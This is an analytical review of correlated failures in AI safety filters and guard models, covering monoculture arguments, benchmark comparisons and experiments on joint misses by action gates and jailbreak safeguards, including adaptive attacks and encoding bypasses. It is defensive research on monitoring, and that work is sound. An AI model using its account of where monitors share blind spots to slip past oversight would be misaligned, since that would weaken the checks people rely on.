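Guard models such as Llama Guard are fine-tuned, so a shared base model may be weaker evidence of shared blind spots than it seems. Shared training data, which Llama Guard 3 and 4 have to some extent, looks like a better warning sign. But these experiments compared models doing different tasks. Safety filters check the same message for much the same hazards, which alone could make their errors overlap more.

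### When there is a fixed number of places

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture does not shut more people out of work. (Raghavan is also a co-author of the 2021 result.) Suppose 100 people apply to 90 firms with one vacancy each. Ten people will end up without a job whether the firms use one ranking or ninety, though they may not be the same ten. Under a shared ranking, someone rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, because once a firm has hired its first choice, the runner-up is at the top of the next firm's list.

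One could object that a single biased algorithm can exclude a whole group under monoculture, whereas ninety algorithms are unlikely to all have the same bias. Hedden and Raghavan reply that people can lose out under varied algorithms even if no algorithm ranks them last. Someone whom every firm ranks second will still be jobless if each firm has a different favourite. Which system is more likely to exclude a group depends on what one assumes about the algorithms. Monoculture is more likely to do so if every possible algorithm puts some group at the bottom, and varied algorithms are more likely to if none does.

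They concede that the argument changes if each firm hires everybody who scores above a fixed threshold. A person would then have a better chance of being hired somewhere if the algorithms varied. They set this case aside for hiring because it would mean that variety creates extra jobs. They also concede that a ranking used by every jury would probably leave more actors without a film award, since one actor can win them all.

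The concession applies to filters, because letting one message through doesn't take a place from another. Suppose a nurse asks the same harmless question about overdoses in five applications, each with a filter that wrongly blocks 5% of harmless messages. If the applications share one filter and its settings, there is a 5% chance that all five block her. With five independent filters, that chance falls to about 3 in 10 million, though the chance that at least one blocks her rises from 5% to 23%. Real filters would all block her more often than independent ones, because many of them would tend to flag a question about overdoses. Still, if a shared filter wrongly blocks her question, every deployer with the same settings blocks it, while some variety among filters would let her try another application.

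The harm of being refused everywhere depends on what the person loses. Bommasani and colleagues draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that people shut out of work or education altogether can't take part in society as equals. On this view, being rejected everywhere is a serious wrong, even though a single rejection isn't. A blocked question is usually a much smaller loss, since the nurse can reword it or look elsewhere. It would be more serious if filters kept people from information they couldn't easily get otherwise, or if repeated flags led companies to close users' accounts.

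The variety of filters that helps the nurse would equally help someone planning a poisoning, who also needs only one filter to let a question through. Reducing exclusion therefore also reduces safety, and the argument from hiring provides no way to weigh the two effects.

Some moderation has limited capacity. A deployer's staff might have time to review only the 100 highest-scoring messages each day. But one company reviewing a message doesn't stop another from reviewing it, so this is closer to the film awards than to the job market. If several companies with the same filter received an identical message, all their reviewers might look at it, or none might.

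### Bias that is easier to find

Hedden and Raghavan suggest that monoculture might make discrimination easier to detect and remove. If all firms use one algorithm's ranking, investigators can trace hiring outcomes directly to that algorithm, whereas if firms use different rankings, the outcomes depend on how the rankings interact and the order in which firms hire.

For filters, the difficulty of tracing outcomes mostly disappears, because one deployer's verdict doesn't affect another's and an auditor can test each filter separately. Thoroughly testing one shared filter still takes less work than testing ninety separate ones, and it is clearer who has to repair it. Bommasani and colleagues note that when many organisations jointly cause people to fail everywhere, no single one may be responsible or have a reason to act. But sharing a filter helps only if somebody tests it and deployers receive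 the repair.

### One algorithm made from many

Hedden and Raghavan accept that varied algorithms can together be more accurate than a single one of similar quality, because they contain more information between them. But they reply that a monoculture could use that information too, by combining the algorithms into an ensemble and giving every decision-maker the result.

A hiring simulation compared three systems for evaluating candidates. Each of 1,000 candidates had a true value, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and firms saw only estimates with random errors that had a standard deviation of 0.5. In the ordinary monoculture, all firms saw the same estimate of a candidate. In the varied system, each firm had its own estimate. In the ensemble, all firms saw the average of those separate estimates. The ensemble produced the best hires for every number of firms, with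 the varied system close behind and the ordinary monoculture further back.

The simulation favours the ensemble because it treats every firm's errors as independent. Averaging ten such estimates cuts the typical error from 0.5 to about 0.16. If the errors had a correlation of 0.4, it would fall only to about 0.34, and adding more estimates would barely help. Hedden and Raghavan say that independence is implausible. They also doubt that ensembles are practical in hiring, because someone would have to collect every recruiter's opinion of every candidate. Filters are easier to combine because software can send one message to several of them, though the operator pays for each. Deployers who share an ensemble still share its remaining errors.

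Another objection, which Hedden and Raghavan consider perhaps the most compelling, is that people who share an algorithm explore less. In one of their models, people repeatedly choose between two options of unknown quality and always take whichever has done better so far. If everyone sees the same record, an unlucky early run can turn all of them away from the better option. Groups with separate records are less likely to all make that mistake. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, evidence pooled from such groups identifies the better option more often.

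This objection applies quite well to moderation. A deployer that blocks a question seldom learns whether the answer would have done harm, and if every deployer blocks the same kind of question, perhaps nobody learns. If deployers used different filters, some would allow the question and could find out. The benefit depends on deployers sharing what they learn, however, and for dangerous requests a deployer would rather have staff review a sample than allow them as an experiment.

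Competition might also limit the damage. A firm profits by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks, so Hedden and Raghavan expect some firms to look for their own information. A deployer could likewise win customers by answering harmless questions that its rivals refuse. It has less to gain from catching harmful messages that its rivals miss, so competition will probably reduce shared false alarms more than shared misses.

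### The older argument about operating systems

Computer security experts had a similar dispute over Microsoft Windows. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that one dominant operating system was a danger to society. They cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. They wrote that the worms Nimda and Slammer had spread quickly because nearly every computer had the same weaknesses. The publisher was a trade association that had already warned about Microsoft's monopoly during antitrust proceedings. The report relied on reasoning and recent outbreaks, and did not compare the existing network with a more varied one.

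Their distinction between redundancy and diversity is the most useful one for filters. A spare computer protects against a random breakdown, but not against an attack that works on both machines. In a later essay, *A Rubicon*, Geer goes further and argues that redundancy increases the risk from deliberate opponents because it copies the vulnerability. Running Llama Guard 3 twice, as in the earlier example, adds redundancy but very little diversity.

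Bruce Schneier, one of the 2003 group, later qualified the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He points out that the Storm worm reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims because computers with the same operating system still had different firewalls, antivirus programs and settings. He adds that diversity takes money and expertise, and that experts can secure one system better than less skilled staff can secure two. Two systems are also hardly diverse compared with the hundreds of potato varieties in South America, and an attacker who can enter through either system will pick the weaker one.

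Applications that share a filter also differ, most importantly in the model it protects, and those differences should stop some attacks from spreading. But many of Schneier's examples are extra defences that an attack has to get through, and a different threshold on the same classifier is a much weaker barrier.

Birman and Schneider (2009) argued in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defence. Schneider (2008) gave the reasoning in more detail in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, the report of an expert workshop on the US Air Force's plan to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. The report groups attacks by what they exploit, and the last column of the table applies this distinction to filters.

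| What the attack exploits | Effect of identical software | Rough equivalent for filters |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration: a mistake in setting up the system | Fewer openings, because experts can secure one standard setup | A deployer forgets to check outputs, or sets a category to "flag" instead of "block" |
| Technology: a flaw in the software | One attack works on every machine | Wording that the classifier misjudges |
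| Trust: a wrong assumption about which machines are safe | The danger remains and needs its own defence | An agent obeys instructions from another agent that an attacker controls |

The workshop recommended going ahead with the standard software because participants believed that configuration mistakes were the easiest and most common targets. They had no data to confirm this. They also wanted automated diversity, because they expected attackers to turn to flaws in the software once the easy targets were gone. Windows Vista already used one form of it, randomly rearranging a program's memory so that an attack relying on a fixed layout would usually crash the program instead of taking it over.

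A standard, well-configured filter would similarly protect deployers who would otherwise set one up badly. Automated diversity is harder to apply to filters. Small random changes to a filter's input might defeat a bypass that depends on an exact string, but they would do little about a language or type of harm the classifier never learned to recognise, because any wording of the request would still get through.

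Identical software can help detect attacks. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis propose that copies of the same program monitor for attacks together and alert one another. Deployers who run their own copies of a guard model could set up a similar network.

### From shared models to shared filters

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international group of experts, warns that widely used general-purpose models can become single points of failure. The concern also applies to shared filters to the extent that it rests on many organisations depending on one component. But a harmful message that a shared filter misses won't always lead to harm, since the model behind it may still refuse. The model can't correct a false alarm at the input, because it never receives the message.

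## Benchmark evidence on common blind spots

Deployers that use filters from different makers may still let the same harmful messages through if those filters have the same gaps. Most published tests of guard models give each model a single accuracy score per dataset. These scores show which datasets many models do badly on, but rarely whether two models miss the same items.

### Where guard models come from

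*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models and listed the base model and training data of each in a table grouped by family.

| Guard models | Maker | Base model | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1, 2 and 3 (four models) | Meta | Llama 2, 3, 3.1 and 3.2 | HH-RLHF and in-house data |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | Llama 4 | In-house data |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | NVIDIA | Llama 3.1 | NVIDIA's own published dataset |
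| ShieldGemma (two sizes) | Google | Gemma 2 | HH-RLHF and in-house data |
| WildGuard | Ai2 | Mistral | WildGuardTrain |
| PolyGuard (two sizes) | Carnegie Mellon and Ai2 | Qwen2.5 | PolyGuardMix |
| Octopus | Alibaba | Qwen2.5 | S-Eval |
| Qwen3Guard (three sizes) | Alibaba | Qwen3 | In-house data |
| YuFeng-XGuard (two sizes) | Alibaba | Qwen3 | XGuard-Train and in-house data |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | gpt-oss | In-house data |

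Eight of the 18 models are built on Alibaba's Qwen models and six on Meta's Llama models. HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset from which Meta took the prompts for the first Llama Guard, is a source of training data for six models from two companies.

The entry for Llama Guard 4 is probably incomplete, because Meta trained it partly on Llama Guard 3's data, which may well include HH-RLHF prompts. Other entries that list "in-house data" could have similar overlaps that the table doesn't show.

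Newer developers draw on the same sources. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small guard model for Russian and English, built on Qwen3 and trained partly on HH-RLHF and on WildGuardMix, a public dataset from Ai2.

### How a common origin could produce common errors

A guard model may keep habits from its base model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that two guards sometimes answered a message instead of judging it, NVIDIA's in 13.6% of cases and IBM's in 11.1%. Young suspects that their original training as general assistants had resurfaced, though the test didn't establish the cause.

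Training data can also leave gaps. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's corpus has 7,621 examples labelled as cybercrime but only 31 labelled as Nazi propaganda. Its developers kept the labels from their sources, including any mistakes. Other classifiers trained on the same labels may learn the same mistakes, such as scoring harmless mentions of some identities as toxic, which Google's Perspective API tends to do. Classifiers that share only prompts are less likely to share mistakes than those that share labels, and Meta took only prompts from Anthropic.

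Language models increasingly write the labels. In *YuFeng-XGuard*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had one large model label each example and another check it, using models such as Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1. They also removed examples whose new label contradicted the original, about 10% of the data. These were presumably some of the hardest cases. Two companies that use the same labelling model could both copy its mistakes into their filters.

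A benchmark might not reveal such mistakes. Wu and colleagues labelled their test items by a majority vote of DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-Plus and Kimi-K2.5, and the first two come from the companies whose models labelled YuFeng-XGuard's training data. If DeepSeek's and Qwen's models both wrongly consider a type of request harmless, their two votes decide the label, and a guard that learned the same mistake from them would be marked correct for allowing it.

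Hazard lists can have a similar effect. Oblakov and colleagues match their categories to the MLCommons list, which Meta also uses, and to the list from Aegis, an NVIDIA safety dataset. One of their categories, child-labour exploitation, has no direct counterpart in Aegis. YuFeng-XGuard takes its hazard categories from S-Eval, a safety benchmark that also supplied the harmful prompts and categories for TRACE. A harm that S-Eval leaves out could therefore be missing from both the training and the test.

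Training on the same data doesn't always lead to the same kind of error. In Wu and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma mostly raised false alarms, while Llama Guard 1 and the larger Llama Guard 3 mostly missed harmful items, although all of them have HH-RLHF in their listed training data. Some of the difference may come from the models' different thresholds for flagging an item, so the same items could still be difficult for all of them.

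### Public prompts and new ones

In November 2025, Young tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts put a questionable request in a professional setting, such as a security audit or a research project. The table gives results for the nine models in Young's comparison, which did not include Llama Guard 4.

The last two columns are estimated from Young's totals, assuming that each model wrongly flagged the ten new harmless prompts at the same rate as harmless prompts overall.

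| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Drop in points | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B (IBM) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 50% | 48% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 59% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 22% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 33% | 25% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 83% | 44% |
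| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 49% | 23% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 49% | 19% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 85% | 38% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 91% | 30% |

The accuracy columns overstate some of the drops because the public set has about 500 harmless prompts and the new set has only ten. Llama Guard 3 8B allows nearly everything, so it scores well on harmless prompts, which raises its accuracy much more on the public set. On harmful prompts alone, it does almost equally badly on both sets. Qwen3Guard does worse on the new set by either measure.

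Young suggests that some models may have seen the public prompts in training, but acknowledges that the test can't prove it. The new prompts may simply be harder. It's also debatable whether a filter should refuse some of them. One asks for a late refund because the customer's grandmother has died, and Young expects a filter to refuse it. Llama Guard's hazard list doesn't cover pleading for a refund, so allowing that prompt seems more like a difference in policy than a blind spot.

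If developers train on the same public prompts, their classifiers' scores on those prompts will rise together, but the classifiers won't get much better at handling unfamiliar ones. A deployer comparing Qwen3Guard with WildGuard on public data would see two strong filters, but both missed most of the harmful prompts in Young's new set.

### Scores by language

Most of the other comparisons report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. When recall and precision differ widely, F1 is close to the lower of the two.

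F1 scores from different datasets are hard to compare because F1 depends heavily on the share of test items that are harmful. In Meta's test, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. A filter with those rates has an F1 score of 77 out of 100 if half the items are harmful, but only 11 if one item in a hundred is.

Lin and colleagues at Alibaba tested their own model and its competitors on two multilingual benchmarks, PolyGuard and RTP-LX. Each benchmark has separate tasks for classifying users' prompts and models' responses. Each cell below gives the F1 score of Llama Guard 3 8B, followed by that of Llama Guard 4.

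| Language | PolyGuard prompts | PolyGuard responses | RTP-LX prompts | RTP-LX responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 76.8 / 74.4 | 70.3 / 66.0 | 54.9 / 43.0 | 66.9 / 62.7 |
| Arabic | 64.1 / 58.2 | 63.7 / 46.7 | 46.6 / 44.4 | 80.0 / 62.1 |
| Chinese | 67.9 / 62.5 | 63.7 / 54.8 | 44.2 / 35.0 | 72.0 / 60.9 |
| Japanese | 64.0 / 59.9 | 65.9 / 52.3 | 49.6 / 52.5 | 74.6 / 63.4 |
| Russian | 69.3 / 64.4 | 69.5 / 56.4 | 47.7 / 38.6 | 79.2 / 71.8 |
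| Average, all languages | 68.5 / 62.4 | 66.3 / 54.7 | 46.1 / 44.3 | 75.2 / 63.3 |

Every model in the comparison scored lower on PolyGuard's Arabic prompts than on its English ones. WildGuard's score fell from 88.8 to 52.8, while that of the larger YuFeng-XGuard fell only from 88.2 to 85.3. Arabic could therefore be a weak spot for both WildGuard and Llama Guard, even though they have different base models. Choosing a filter with strong Arabic results would probably help more than choosing one with a different base model.

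The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. On RTP-LX responses, Llama Guard 3 scored higher in Arabic than in English. In Wu and colleagues' test, 17 of the 18 models scored higher on Chinese prompts than on English ones. The other model, Llama Guard 4, scored 57.4 in Chinese and 69.1 in English.

Lin and colleagues were testing their own model, and some of their choices may have favoured it. They used a threshold of 0.5 for its verdicts on prompts and 0.8 for those on responses, but describe no similar adjustment for Llama Guard. They also trained it on data from many public safety benchmarks, chiefly S-Eval, which is also one of their tests. The comparison between Llama Guard 3 and 4 is less open to this objection because neither model is theirs.

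### Fifteen guards on ten tasks

Oblakov and colleagues are also not neutral, since they work for HiveTraceLab, which makes a guard they tested. They ran 35 guards on 44 datasets and published a closer comparison of the eleven best overall and four other widely used models. The table covers all ten tasks in that comparison. It gives recall instead of F1 for attacks with no harmless items.

| Task | Measure | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 4 | Best of fifteen |
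|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0, English prompts | F1 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Aegis 2.0, English responses | F1 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Ordinary Russian requests | F1 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Disguised Russian requests | F1 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Russian responses | F1 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| English prompt injections | Recall | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Russian prompt injections | Recall | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.999 |
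| S-Eval, plain harmful prompts | Recall | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| S-Eval, prompts with attacks added | Recall | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| ToxicChat | F1 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

The disguised requests use tricks such as random capitals, inserted symbols and Russian typed with the wrong keyboard layout. HiveTraceGuard-Pro came first on ordinary Russian requests and Russian prompt injections, two test sets that its developers assembled. At least 27.1% of the Russian injection set also appears in the model's training data. HiveTraceGuard-Pro ranks third across the whole suite, but fifth without the three groups of tests its developers made.

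Oblakov and colleagues disclose these overlaps, and their audit shows how easily developers can miss them. The English injection set is a translation of the Russian one, yet the search for copied text found an overlap of only 0.07% because it compared texts within a single language. Other developers who check for copied test items the same way could also miss translated ones.

The response scores need particular caution because the researchers gave every guard the reply without the user's question. Llama Guard normally judges a reply in the context of a conversation, so its low scores on Russian responses may partly reflect this setup.

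Many guards can also raise the same false alarms. On the hard version of OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals, the median guard in the suite wrongly flagged 58% of items. Any two guards in the worse half must therefore share false alarms on at least 16% of the items. Someone blocked by one of these guards would often still be blocked after switching to another.

### Newer versions are not always better

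Llama Guard 4 did better than Llama Guard 3 in Meta's own English test, but the outside tests mostly point the other way. Llama Guard 4 scored lower on eight of the ten tasks in the fifteen-guard comparison. It was also lower on all three tasks that Wu and colleagues tested:

| What the guard judged | Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 | Llama Guard 4, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 73.1 | 66.5 |
| Models' reasoning before they answered | 63.1 | 50.7 |
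| Models' final answers | 66.0 | 62.9 |

In Lin and colleagues' tests, however, the newer model scored higher on prompts from a later version of S-Eval (63.6 compared with 54.6) and slightly higher on responses from BeaverTails, another public dataset.

Some of these differences are trade-offs. On the disguised Russian requests, Llama Guard 4 cut the miss rate from 38% to 16% but raised the false alarm rate from 8% to 24%. That might suit a deployer worried about evasion but not a customer-service company. On ordinary Russian requests, its miss rate fell only from 43% to 38%, while its false alarm rate rose from 2% to 7%.

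Upgrading a safety classifier may not close a particular gap, and it may open another. If a hosted service upgrades its filter because the new version scores better on average, customers whose traffic resembles the datasets where it scores worse could all become less safe on the same day. Testing both versions on a sample of their own traffic would help them find out beforehand.

### What accuracy scores leave out

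Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful messages. The three cases below show what could happen to 1,000 harmful messages, and the filters' accuracy scores would be identical in all three.

| | Different misses | Independent misses | Identical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first filter misses | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Only the second filter misses | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Both miss | 0 | 10 | 100 |
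| Neither misses | 800 | 810 | 900 |
| Joint miss rate | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Error correlation | −0.11 | 0 | 1 |

Running both filters in sequence would stop every message in the first case, but in the last case the second filter would stop no additional messages. The published 10% figures are consistent with both cases.

Different scores don't prove that filters make different mistakes. Lin and colleagues tested the 8B Qwen3Guard model on RTP-LX prompts and measured an F1 score of 84.8 in its strict mode and 48.9 in its loose mode. Someone who saw only the scores might take the two modes for unrelated filters.

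Accuracy scores show that filters share misses when the miss rates are high enough. If two filters each miss 75% of harmful items, at least 50% of the items must get past both. If each misses everything, all their misses are shared. Wu and colleagues tested prompts disguised with codes such as Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. The first Llama Guard, WildGuard and Octopus all scored zero, meaning they caught none of the harmful prompts in that group. The three filters come from different makers and are built on three different base-model families, so the failure can't be due to a common base model.

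Another example in Young's results is a set of 28 prompts that presented a request as company business. The most successful guard caught only 25% of them, and the guards' combined error rate was 96.8%, which allows at most nine correct verdicts in total. Even if each was on a different prompt, at least 19 of the prompts got no correct verdict from any guard. Again, some of the labels are open to dispute. One published prompt asks how a company detects subtle deterioration in its machinery, which a reasonable filter might allow.

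Young also found that 291 of the 1,445 prompts were misclassified by at least seven of the ten guards. If each guard had erred independently at its own average rates for harmful and harmless prompts, the expected number would be about 140. The excess is good evidence that the guards' errors are correlated, though not that shared lineage is the cause. The ten guards include three versions of Llama Guard and pairs of models from Google and IBM, but some prompts may be difficult for every guard.

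Researchers could often measure the overlap in guards' misses from tests they have already run. Young compared pairs of guards with McNemar's test, which counts the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Publishing those counts separately for harmful prompts, along with each guard's misses, would let readers calculate every pair's joint miss rate. Yang measured joint errors directly, as did Alotaibi and Ahmed.

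## Experiments that count how often different filters fail together

The earlier formula for the joint miss rate applied to two filters with the same miss rate. If two filters judge the same items but have different miss rates, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their misses is φ (phi, written ρ earlier), the formula becomes

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the rate at which independent filters would fail together, and the second is the extra overlap. Accuracy scores alone aren't enough to calculate φ, so both filters have to be run on the same items and their shared failures counted. Yang did this for filters that check agents' actions, and Alotaibi and Ahmed did it for safeguards against jailbreaks.

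### Five gates and 560 harmful actions

Yang's test set contains 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, such as shell commands. Of these, 560 are labeled "block" because they would, for example, leak data or destroy files. Yang ran every action through five action gates. One was a rule layer that searches an action's text for 174 patterns. The other four were general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three Claude models from Anthropic (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus).

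The table shows two of the ten possible pairs. A harmful action counts as missed if the gate allowed it or only gave a warning.

| Pair of gates | Individual miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Actual joint miss rate | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) | 0.43 |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) | −0.02 |

Opus missed 59 harmful actions, and Haiku caught only 30 of those. If the two judges' errors had been independent, Haiku would have caught about 53. The rule layer caught 52 of the 59, even though it misses more than Haiku does overall. This is probably because the rule layer matches patterns while the judges interpret meaning, so they find different actions hard to catch.

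Yang turns these results into "multiplication-equivalent layers", the number of independent layers that would produce the observed joint miss rate. For Haiku and Opus, that number is the n for which 0.105 multiplied by itself n times gives 0.052:

n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3

Two independent judges would count as 2 layers, but the second judge here adds only about a third of a layer. When the miss rates differ, the calculation uses their geometric mean, which is 11.9% for the rules and Opus. That pair counts as 2.06 layers.

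The scale can mislead when one gate is much weaker than the other. Suppose one gate misses 50% of harmful actions and a second misses 5%, and the first gate also misses everything the second does. The first gate then adds nothing, but the formula still gives 1.6 layers. Yang therefore reports each pair's lowest possible value alongside its actual one. That minimum is close to 1 for most of the main results, so the difference between 1.3 and 2.06 isn't an artefact of the scale.

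### When a gate refers the decision to a person

Gates in this test could also return "review", which passes the decision to a human. GPT-5.5 did this for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, far more often than any other gate. If a review counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of harmful actions and was easily the most accurate judge. If it counts as a miss, the figure is 9.8%, which is about average. Yang reports both rates because the right choice depends on whether the deployer has someone available to review actions.

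On the stricter count, which treats a review as a miss, φ was between 0.33 and 0.60 for the six pairs of judges, and each pair was worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers. For the four pairs that combined rules with a judge, φ was between −0.03 and 0.05, and each pair was worth 1.86 to 2.09 layers. On the more generous count, the pairs of judges were worth 1.21 to 1.57 layers and the pairs with rules were worth 1.80 to 2.13, so on either count a judge paired with rules was worth more layers than two judges.

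Adding more judges helped less than their individual scores would suggest. On the stricter count, all three Claude judges missed the same 32 harmful actions, whereas fewer than two shared misses would be expected if their errors were independent. GPT-5.5 caught 13 of those 32, and the rule layer caught 28.

A gate can also improve on its own without helping the combination. Yang tested an extra set of rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. Any three of the judges together would already have stopped every additional harmful action that these rules caught.

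### A judge from another company

Three of the four judges came from Anthropic, so their failures might have overlapped because they shared a maker. Yang checked this by running a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, on 431 of the harmful actions. On the stricter count, its pairs with the other judges were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude models. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, whose makers are in different countries, had a φ of 0.50.

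Pairs of GPT-5.5 and a Claude model did slightly better, at 1.34 to 1.44 layers. But Yang had no record of the exact version of GPT-5.5 or the settings behind its answers, so the small advantage may not come from using models from different companies. These results suggest that replacing one company's language-model judge with another's would leave many of the same misses.

It is unclear how much of the overlap comes from some actions being hard for every judge, the effect Eckhardt and Lee described. Yang estimated each action's difficulty from the mistakes of gates outside the pair. Difficulty explained from 32% to 62% of the extra joint misses, depending on which gates Yang used for the estimate and how reviews counted. The rest might come from common training data or something else the judges share, or from difficulty that the estimate didn't capture.

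### How far the agent test can be trusted

The actions in Yang's test were fixed beforehand, and nobody was trying to get them past the gates. An attacker who knows the rule layer's patterns can write an action that matches none of them. Values near 2 therefore apply to ordinary harmful actions and are weak evidence about actions designed to defeat both gates.

The rule layer also had some advantages in this test. Yang developed it, and all three collections in the main test set came from the same project. The developers had tuned the rules on one collection and added rules after finding gaps with another. On those two, the layer missed about 6% of harmful actions. On the third, which covers areas that the default rules don't target, such as cloud accounts and software supply chains, it missed 46 of 87, or 52.9%. At that rate, even a layer that fails independently of the other filter would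 let through about half of the harmful actions that filter misses.

Yang also tested the filters on 558 harmful code snippets from another team's benchmark. The rule layer missed 431 of them and the Claude judges missed between 336 and 407, on the stricter count. The misses of the rule layer and a judge were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence. They still overlapped less than the misses of two judges did, but the near-perfect separation in the main test seems to depend partly on the examples in that test.

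Even in the main test, finding no correlation doesn't prove there was none. Yang set limits in advance for how close to independence the pairs with rules had to be, and none of the four pairs passed the main test after Yang corrected for testing several pairs. Only two actions got past both the rules and GPT-5.5, so the data for that pair are compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative association to a strong positive one.

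The evidence for overlap between judges is stronger. Yang repeated the test with fixed versions of the Claude models, and pairs of them again counted as 1.2 to 1.4 layers on the stricter count. Individual results varied much more. Sonnet 5 missed 95 harmful actions in the main test, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in the repeat but raised many more false alarms. The degree of overlap may therefore change less than miss rates when a model is updated, but one repeat with closely related models is weak evidence for that.

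### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied the case that Yang left out, in which an attacker knows about the safeguard and adapts to it. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, and later repeated the work with Llama 2 from the same year. The seven were:

- a guard model with 8 billion parameters,
- two probes, which are small classifiers that read the protected model's internal activations,
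- a filter that looks for improbable text,
- a check for unusual strings of characters,
- a system prompt that encourages the model to refuse,
- a wrapper that alters copies of the prompt slightly and compares the model's answers.

An automated attacker tried to get harmful answers to 100 requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed assessed its success with their three measures, and the results for Vicuna vary a good deal between measures.

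| What they measured | What the attacker does | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the same requests get past each safeguard | Prepares a new prompt for each safeguard | φ of 0.49 to 0.65 for the 15 pairs without the guard model |
| Whether the same prompt gets past two safeguards | Reuses one prompt | φ from 0.02 to 1.00, mostly reflecting how often each safeguard acts |
| Whether a request gets past the whole stack | Attacks all the safeguards together | More successes than the separate tests predicted |

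The high correlations in the first row may not reflect shared weaknesses in the safeguards, because an attack can succeed on the same requests twice even without safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack three times on unprotected Vicuna and compared which requests succeeded each time. The average φ between runs was 0.620. Only five of the 15 pairs of safeguards exceeded that baseline, by at most 0.026, while the three φ values averaged to get the baseline differed from one another by up to 0.094. The experiment therefore found no pair of safeguards whose failures were clearly more correlated than the successes of repeated attacks on the unprotected model.

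Most of the overlap seems to occur because some requests are easier to get answered than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against unprotected Vicuna, the average φ for the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. By that measure, difficulty accounts for 71% of the correlation; a second method gave 83%. On Llama 2, where far fewer attacks succeeded, the first method gave only 34%.

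A request that gets past two safeguards does the same damage whether they share a blind spot or the request is hard for every safeguard to stop. But the cause matters when choosing a remedy, because a different maker's filter won't help much against requests that nearly all filters miss. Some of the difficulty in this experiment also came from Vicuna, which readily answered some harmful requests and not others. Deployers whose filters protect different models might share less of that difficulty.

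### When a high correlation means that nothing happened

The second row of the table shows how easily φ can mislead. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts. The text filter and one of the probes blocked none of them, so in both cases the user received Vicuna's own answer. Yet the two had a φ of exactly 1.00, which would normally suggest that they share every weakness. Two other safeguards blocked almost no prompts.

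The guard model was at the opposite extreme, blocking 786 of the 800 prompts. Its correlations with the other safeguards in the first test were all 0.11 or lower. This is weak evidence of independence, because a filter that misses so few prompts has few failures that could overlap with those of other filters. Joint failure is easiest to measure in filters that fail fairly often, so the filters a deployer would most want to use are hard to study.

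The guard model's success also depended on the attack. In the main attack, 3% of attempts got a harmful answer past it. In a second attack, 19% did, even though that attacker tried about one-thirtieth as many prompts per request. The other six safeguards all did better against the second attack than against the main one. If Alotaibi and Ahmed had used only the main attack, they would have greatly overestimated how reliable their best safeguard was.

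### What happens when safeguards run together

To predict how a stack of safeguards will perform, a deployer might test each one separately and count the requests that defeat all of them. For the six safeguards other than the guard model, that method predicted that 47% of attacks on Vicuna would succeed. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six together, 57% succeeded. The best of the six let through 65% on its own, so combining them helped, but less than half as much as predicted. On Llama 2, the prediction was 1.3% and the result was 6.3%.

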